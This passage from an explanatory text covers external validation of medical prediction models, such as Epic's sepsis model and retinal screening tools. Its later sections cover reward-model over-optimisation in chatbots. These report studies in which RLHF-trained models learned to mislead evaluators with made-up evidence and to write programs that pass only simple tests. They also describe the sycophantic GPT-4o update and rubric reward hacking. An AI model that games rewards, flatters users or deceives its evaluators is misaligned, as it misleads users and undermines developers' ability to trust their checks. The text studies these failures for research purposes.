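To isolate the effect of labelling practice, a team can ask the original labellers to label some cases from the new site, and the new site's labellers to label some of the original cases. The table gives two hypothetical results for a model that agreed with the labels on 90% of cases at the original site and 80% at the new one.

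| Cases | Labellers | Agreement if labelling practice differs | Agreement if the cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 90% | 90% |
| Old | Local | 81% | 89% |
| New | Original | 89% | 81% |
| New | Local | 80% | 80% |

In a third possible pattern, agreement is low only when local labellers judge new cases. The two groups of labellers then probably disagree about a kind of case that is rare at the old site. Crossed labels like these would have helped explain the disappointing hospital pilots that Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

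Crossed labels don't show which group is right. They can also fail to reveal a change in how the inputs relate to the truth, because labellers who see only what the model sees may misread the new cases in the same way. Detecting that change requires a subset of cases from each site with verified answers.

### A label that depends on doctors' suspicion

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before sepsis develops. Having doctors review the records is the best way to identify past cases, but it is too slow for hundreds of thousands of patients, so researchers apply a rule to the electronic records instead.

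The most common rule for defining sepsis in research is Sepsis-3. In applying it, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, starting at around the same time. The patient's organ failure score must also rise by at least two points between 48 hours before the infection was suspected and 24 hours after.

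Cultures and antibiotics both require a clinician's order, so the sepsis label depends partly on the clinician's suspicion. If nobody suspects or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient is labelled as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. A hospital that orders cultures for every fever may also record more sepsis than one that has identical patients but orders them more selectively.

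The recorded onset can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A warning three hours before the recorded onset might therefore come after a good doctor would have acted.

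### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a regression formula with the same weights at every hospital. Epic built it on data from three health organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold for alerts, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

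Some of the gap came from the labels. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, says that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The patients were also different, so nobody can say how much of the gap the definition explains.

A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the model warned doctors of anything they didn't already suspect. The study scored the model over three different periods of 77,582 stays.

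| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed such orders before the patient met the criteria that set the label's onset.

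Differences in length of stay distort these figures. Each patient's score was the highest in the stretch, so a longer stretch gave the model more chances of a high score. Septic patients typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, which probably makes the two lower figures too low. Over whole stays, the septic patients were in hospital for much longer, which probably makes 0.87 too high. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is the fairer comparison, although the earlier predictions were also based on less data. That fall is consistent with the researchers' view, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicion. An Epic spokesperson replied that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients.

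Michigan's results were not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and got an average AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest in the two hospitals with the most sepsis (12% of patients) and highest in the two with the least (4–5%). This suggests that the mix of patients affects the AUC, since hospitals with a lot of sepsis probably have many other very ill patients who are hard to tell apart from the septic ones.

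The Epic sepsis model also did badly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7%, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

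The 14.7% figure (550 out of 3,730) overstates the share of septic patients the alert caught in time, because it leaves out 1,703 whose alerts fell outside the window. Out of all 5,433 septic patients, the alert caught 10% in time. The researchers suspect that the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, differed from those in Epic's original data. But the department, the definition of sepsis and the time window also differed from those in Michigan, so the study can't single out a cause.

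### Version 2, trained on local patients

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Health systems can train it further on their own past patients. Wong's team tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had each done this. The AUC was 0.82 in Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

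Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The shared patients and labels make this a much better comparison than one between separate studies. The comparison may still favour version 2 a little, because doctors saw only version 2's alerts, which could have influenced the labels.

The AUC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Version 2 therefore seems to detect some cases of sepsis before doctors act on them, which version 1 did not do in Michigan.

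The mix of cases probably explains part of the variation between the four systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60–72% of sepsis began in the emergency department, compared with 39–44% at the other two. Sepsis that patients arrive with tends to be easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. The AUCs also leave out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model has no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

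In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much changing the label can change the results. They trained version 2 locally on Sepsis-3, ran it silently for about six months in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and tested the scores from 198,494 visits against Sepsis-3 and two other definitions. SEP-1 is used to report hospital quality to the government, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public-health definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

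| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median hours from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

All three tests used the same patients, inputs and model. The definitions differ in when sepsis begins as well as who has it, so they also determine how many hours of data the model has before onset. The model's AUC was highest on a definition it had not been trained on, so a high AUC under one definition doesn't show that the model learned that definition best.

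In the same study, the AUC also depended on the mix of cases. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, so including them makes the test easier.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did no worse before doctors recognised sepsis. That holds for predictions made before cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. The area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to rise with the share of septic patients, went up for those same predictions. The restricted test may therefore have contained a sicker group, in which case the lower AUC doesn't show that the model was relying on doctors' suspicion.

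Researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they tested each hour's score on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures matter more to a nurse who has to answer every alert. Wong's team also tested individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, so the size of the drop depends on the method.

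### Retinal models outside the eye clinic

Models that grade diabetic eye disease have moved from hospital cameras to cheap portable ones. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a model from Singapore trained on photographs of dilated eyes. For the test, field workers with little training went from house to house at 20 sites in India and photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera.

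In 20,489 eyes, the model identified 62.7% of referable cases, meaning those with moderate or worse disease. Models tested on hospital photographs have typically identified around 90%. Of the eyes the model called referable, only 29.6% were referable according to the graders.

The camera is an obvious possible cause, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The graders saw every photograph of an eye, while the model received only those centred on the macula, so some of the disease it "missed" may have been visible only in the other photographs. People also found the photographs hard to grade. The two sets of graders agreed with each other on referable disease with a kappa of 0.60, and the model agreed with the final grades with a kappa of 0.47. Photographing some of the same eyes with a hospital camera would have helped to separate the effect of the camera from that of the patients.

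Two field studies from 2026 have better headline results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartphone-based camera with built-in AI at a general outpatient clinic in Liberia. The camera detected referable disease in 10 of the 11 people who had it and correctly cleared 99.7% of the others. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 59% to 100%. Most participants had no known diabetes, which made the high specificity easier to achieve.

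The Liberian figures also cover only people with at least one gradable eye. Of the 80 participants with known diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye, and the study had already excluded 232 people, most of them with cataracts, because the camera could not get a usable picture. Staff referred people with unusable pictures to an eye clinic, but only 218 of the 739 people referred for any reason completed an examination there. A screening programme has to count people with unusable pictures, even if a test of the model leaves them out.

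The other study, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026), compared a commercial system's results with one ophthalmologist's grades for 1,051 patients at an Italian hospital. The system flagged all 25 patients with referable disease, but only 110 of the 185 with any retinopathy. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% or 59.5%, depending on the definition of a positive case. It also flagged 246 people without referable disease. None of the patients had severe disease, partly because the study excluded anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy, so the results don't show how well the system detects severe disease.

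All three studies used new graders as well as new patients, and the models' original graders didn't label any of the new photographs. The studies measure how well each system matches local graders, but they can't show how much of any shortfall comes from different grading standards.

### Annotators the model has never seen

A model can also fail when the people who produce the data change. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets written by crowd workers. For two of them, the workers wrote multiple-choice questions. For the third, they wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Such datasets often depend on a few people, and in one, a single worker wrote 24% of the questions.

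The researchers trained a language model, BERT, on everything except the work of five people, then tested it on those people's work. They compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five such groups they tried. On the other two datasets, it was lower for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

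Geva's team tested whether the people missing from the training data had written harder questions. They held out one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10–30% of that worker's examples into the training data. On both question datasets, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The questions were therefore not especially hard, and the model had needed examples of that person's writing. On the third dataset, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 people, adding the worker's examples made little difference.

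This is partly because BERT could often identify the most prolific authors from their writing, and who wrote a question helped to predict its answer. Adding the author's identity to the input raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

These workers wrote the text as well as the answers, so a new worker changed both the inputs and the labelling. The results therefore don't show how much worse a model would do if new people only labelled existing text. BERT is also long out of date, and newer models may depend less on one person's style. But a change of dataset can still be a problem for newer language models, as it was for the emotion model that Kucharski discusses.

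A similar problem affects medical images when one patient's scans are in both the training and test data. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (Chen, Liu and Cheng, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 types of model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. It used 3,134 scans from 639 people, but its developers divided the data by scan rather than by person, so a model could have been tested on someone whose earlier scan it had trained on. The results therefore can't show how well the models would do with new patients.

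### How rarely developers test elsewhere

Recent reviews suggest that most medical models are never tested on data from another source. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found external validation in 20 of 264 studies (7.6%), and *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of work on cervical cancer, found it in 13%. *The Application of Machine Learning in Sports Medicine* reports that 96% of studies in that field relied mainly on internal tests. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* found a higher rate of external validation, 21.6%, but all the externally validated models in that review were conventional statistical models.

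*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that about one in three models that predict kidney injury in intensive care had been tested at a new site. Where studies reported results for both the original and new sites, the AUC was often about 0.05 to 0.1 lower at the new one. Most of these tests used public databases, which are convenient but may not represent the hospital that wants to use the model.

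Wide use doesn't guarantee much testing either. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted version 1 of the sepsis model, but Patel's team found only three studies of it that met their criteria.

Testing a model at one new site also gives little information about how it will perform at others. In Wong's study, each health system had tens of thousands of visits, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC was only about 0.01 either way. But the four AUCs differed by up to 0.10. If the four systems were a random sample, a rough 95% prediction interval for a fifth system's AUC would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Adding more systems would narrow this interval far more than adding patients at the same four.

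### When alerts change the labels

After a hospital starts using a model, the model's alerts affect treatment and therefore the labels in later data. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet the definition of sepsis if nobody saw the alerts. The alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 of the other 80, whose organs are failing for another reason. Those 10 now meet the definition too, so the model appears to be right 30 times instead of 20.

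But suppose early treatment also prevents organ failure in 10 of the original 20 patients. They no longer meet the definition, so the count goes back to 20. The hospital's recorded rate of sepsis is unchanged, although the alerts have changed the labels of 20 patients. Ten of them gained the sepsis label, which makes the model look better than it is. The other 10 lost it because early treatment worked, so their alerts are counted as false alarms.

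Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They are somewhat reassured because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived, and because doctors had already been receiving alerts from version 1. But the example shows why a steady rate is weak evidence. Also, if the local training data came from the years when version 1 was active, version 2 may have learned from labels that version 1's alerts had influenced.

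Changed labels can also distort estimates of a model's benefit. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once doctors received alerts. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis. If staff had become more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts had saved no lives.

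Running the model silently, so that nobody sees its scores, avoids this problem. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both did this. Wong's team could not, because the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position can introduce a new version on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare the wards. It can also have doctors who haven't seen the alerts review a sample of records, including some from patients who had no culture ordered.

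### A plan for testing a model in a new place

1. Hold out whole sites, the most recent period and some of the labellers. Keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split. If there are several sites, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each. Report every result as well as the average.

2. Before looking at the test data, write down the definition of a positive case, the time window and what counts as one prediction. Fix the threshold too. The score that caught 60% of sepsis was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold borrowed from elsewhere could perform very differently. Wong's team worked out these thresholds from the test data, which is fine for comparing hospitals but doesn't show how a threshold chosen in advance would have done. A hospital can choose one on last year's patients and test it on this year's.

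3. Run the model silently on everyone it is meant for. Count unusable photographs, missing scores and excluded patients, and report what would happen to those people in practice.

4. If the score falls, collect crossed labels for a random sample of cases from each site, and verify some of them by a better method. If the new site has no outcomes yet, experts' estimates may be good enough to train on, as in the temperature experiment by Hardy and colleagues, but they can't confirm that the model is accurate there.

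5. Report results for subgroups at the threshold that staff will use, with the number of positive cases in each. In Tuttle's study, one threshold caught 67% of septic patients over 69 but only 35% of those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. The AUC was actually higher for the younger group (0.87 against 0.75), so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the problem.

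6. Compare the timing of the model's warnings with the moment when staff first act. A correct alert about a patient who is already receiving antibiotics adds little.

7. Retest after deployment, both on a schedule and whenever the camera, the software, the guidelines or the definition changes. Record which alerts staff saw and what they did next, so that later teams can separate labels that the model may have influenced from the rest before they retrain it.

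## Optimising a system against a model of human judgement

A developer can train a chatbot against a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would like them. The chatbot's replies then change to suit the reward model, whereas a hospital's patients don't change to suit its sepsis model. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, training makes that kind more common. A reward model can therefore predict people's preferences well on ordinary replies and still be a poor guide for training.

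### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually learns from raters' choices between two replies to the same request. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn such choices into scores, gives the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

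$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

summed over all the pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the total if the chosen reply is 1 point ahead, and 1.31 if it is 1 point behind. Only differences count, so a score of 5 means nothing until there is another score to compare it with.

Human preferences are hard to predict even before anyone optimises against the predictions. Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on a public set of human preferences in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, and all had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four simple features, including the reply's length and toxicity, raised the AUC to as high as 0.84. This gain doesn't make the models safer to optimise against, because a chatbot can easily learn to write longer replies.

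The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer adjusts the chatbot itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drift from the starting model. KL divergence measures this drift by comparing the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the new model's replies. Best-of-n sampling also causes drift, with a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for the best of 100.

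### Why optimisation finds the errors

An ordinary test averages over all its cases, so a large error on one reply in 1,000 barely affects the result. But optimisation searches for high scores, which a reply can get by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose each reply's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 replies scores about 3.5. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of that reply's score, or about 1.8. The rest is error, although the average error over all 100 replies is expected to be zero.

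If the error variance is 4 instead, the winning score rises to about 5.6, but only a fifth of that, or 1.1, is quality. The less accurate reward model selects a worse reply and gives it a higher score, so a developer who looked only at the scores would choose that model.

With normal errors, more optimisation still helps. In the first case, the best of 10,000 replies has an average quality of 2.7. More optimisation eventually stops helping if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains something for which the reward model mistakenly gives a bonus unrelated to quality, and these bonuses are so large and varied that the reply with the biggest one always wins. As the number of replies grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its average quality is 1.1 for the best of 10, 1.6 for the best of 100,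 0.8 for the best of 1,000, and about 0 for the best of 10,000, which is no better than a reply picked at random.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that strong optimisation can make a bad kind of reply more common even if its average score is lower than that of other replies, because a few of the bad replies are mistakenly given extremely high scores.

### Experiments with a model as the truth

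Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in models that are now long out of date. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised versions of GPT-3 against those. As optimisation increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

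$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors independent of quality could not have made the gold score fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

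How much drift is useful depends on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift. Once $K$ passes a limit set by the data, more drift brings no further gain and may do harm. The limit grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the useful drift but raises the best achievable gain by only 41%. The formula fitted the team's experiments closely, though these too used a reward model as the truth.

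Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) asked in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* whether the most accurate judge is also the best one to train against. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two texts and writes a verdict. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Some of these wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. Each judge then repeatedly chose between two new stories from a writing model, which trained on the choices.

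The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size when tested on stories by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained writers that reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head contests. Even within a single training run, one reasoning judge trained a better writer at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer.

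The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm. A bigger problem is that the gold judge is also a model. It came from the same family as the smaller judges and gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared tendencies with the verdict-only judges. When the team asked a different model to compare the stories, it picked those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated writer opened with the same line, and human readers might not have rated them so highly.

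### One score for people who want different things

People also want different things from the same chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all of them. A reward model could allow for this by adjusting its scores to what each user asks for.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on this ability. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies in different styles, and then a request to match each reply. For example, one request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model had to score the matching reply above the other three. The best one did so 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it ranked the four replies in the same order for three paraphrases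 of a request only 16.34% of the time. Another reward model was almost as accurate (49.16%) and gave consistent rankings 57.95% of the time.

Because language models wrote both the requests and the replies, real users might sometimes disagree about which reply fits best. The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when someone trains a chatbot against these reward models. Given the results of Raychev and colleagues, the top scorer may not be the best one to train against.

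### When the raters are wrong

A gold model is right by definition, so experiments that use one can't reveal mistakes in the human judgements that a real reward model copies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. For a reward model trained on people's choices, it helps to split the error by where it came from:

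$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{raters' shared error} + \text{reward model's own error}$$

More labels and a larger reward model can shrink only the last term.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of a language model's answers with whether those answers were correct. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators' quick checks.

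| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

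Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained model produced more convincing made-up evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The model in training was given only the openings, and about 86–88% of these were too short to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mostly learn only to sound correct. The full analysis on ICLR Blogposts describes a new run with the general reward model, in which a newer language model and the reward model both received the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that they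 had deliberately limited what the reward model was given, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

Chandna and colleagues reran only that one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. The same fault was milder in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The study does support the narrower claim that training can reward persuasion when neither the system nor its judge can check the answer.

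A commercial product provides better evidence that approval can mislead developers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

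The tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

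Later research explains how a mild bias in ratings can become a strong one in a chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that raters are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores agreeing replies 0.41 points higher. If the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and the scores differ in no other way, best-of-10 sampling will pick an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the ten agrees, which happens 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time.

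Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it on public reward models. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy rarer. A developer can run this check before training to predict whether training is likely to increase or reduce sycophancy. The 30–40% may reflect the reward models' own errors as well as the raters'. The researchers also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, as ChatGPT's users did, but they haven't tested this.

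### Limits on drift, ensembles and fresh labels

A limit on drift reduces the damage from both kinds of error, but it also restricts improvement. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score for a given amount of drift. Raychev's team tried five strengths of penalty. The weakest gave the best result, with a peak gold rating of 1,122, while the strongest peaked at 357 and lost most of the improvement. The best limit varies by project, so developers have to find it by measuring quality as drift increases.

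An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results. In the earlier example with an error variance of 4, averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut the variance to 1 and raise the quality of the best of 100 from 1.1 to 1.8. But if 3 of the 4 units of variance are shared because the reward models all learned from the same raters, the average has an error variance of 3.25, and quality rises only to 1.2. Oprea and Bâra's review of the field also concludes that ensembles help but leave blind spots that a system can exploit.

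Developers who know about a particular bias can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. But training then also optimises against the detector that measures agreement, which makes errors of its own. In the 2024 study of direct preference training, correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

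Fresh labels on the chatbot's new replies should help most with the reward model's own errors, because they cover replies it has started to overrate. But the labels have to come from a better judge. Raychev's team collected new comparisons throughout training, always from the same judge, and one writer's gold rating still fell from 803 to 501. People may not be better judges either. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained in all three settings, so fresh labels from them would have been less accurate than the old ones. It makes sense to give raters more time and information as the chatbot improves, and to verify some of their labels.

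### Rubrics and checkable outcomes

Developers can also replace a general preference with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that experts can write for each request. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong checker. A panel of three leading models then checked the replies against the same criteria.

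With the weak checker, the reward rose much more than the panel's score. In medicine, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak checker had newly marked as met since the previous test, from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong checker kept improving.

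A better checker can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more extreme case from medical consultations. Coverage of the rubric's items rose by 5 points, while the appropriateness of the replies, which training did not reward, fell by 28. An expert's rubric could fail in the same way, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything it should avoid.

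Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step.

Rewarding checkable outcomes is the best remedy where they exist, because it keeps raters' errors out of the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of an imitation of human approval, correctness improved, and the model's remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The check has to cover everything required of the answer, though. Rewarding programs for passing only the two simplest tests produced programs that passed those tests without being correct. If nobody can check the outcome, it may still be possible to give the judge the information needed to assess the answer, as Chandna and colleagues did by supplying the stories.

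Whatever the reward, the developer needs a measure of quality that isn't used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from another model family grades the system's replies to unfamiliar requests every 20 steps. The choice of family matters, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a judge related to the one used in training found less damage than unrelated judges did. Mahmoud's team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write replies with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same replies without it. This difference in likelihood stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward was still rising. Both signals depend on models, so the developer should also have people verify a random sample of replies at several stages of training, and keep the version from before verified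 quality began to fall.
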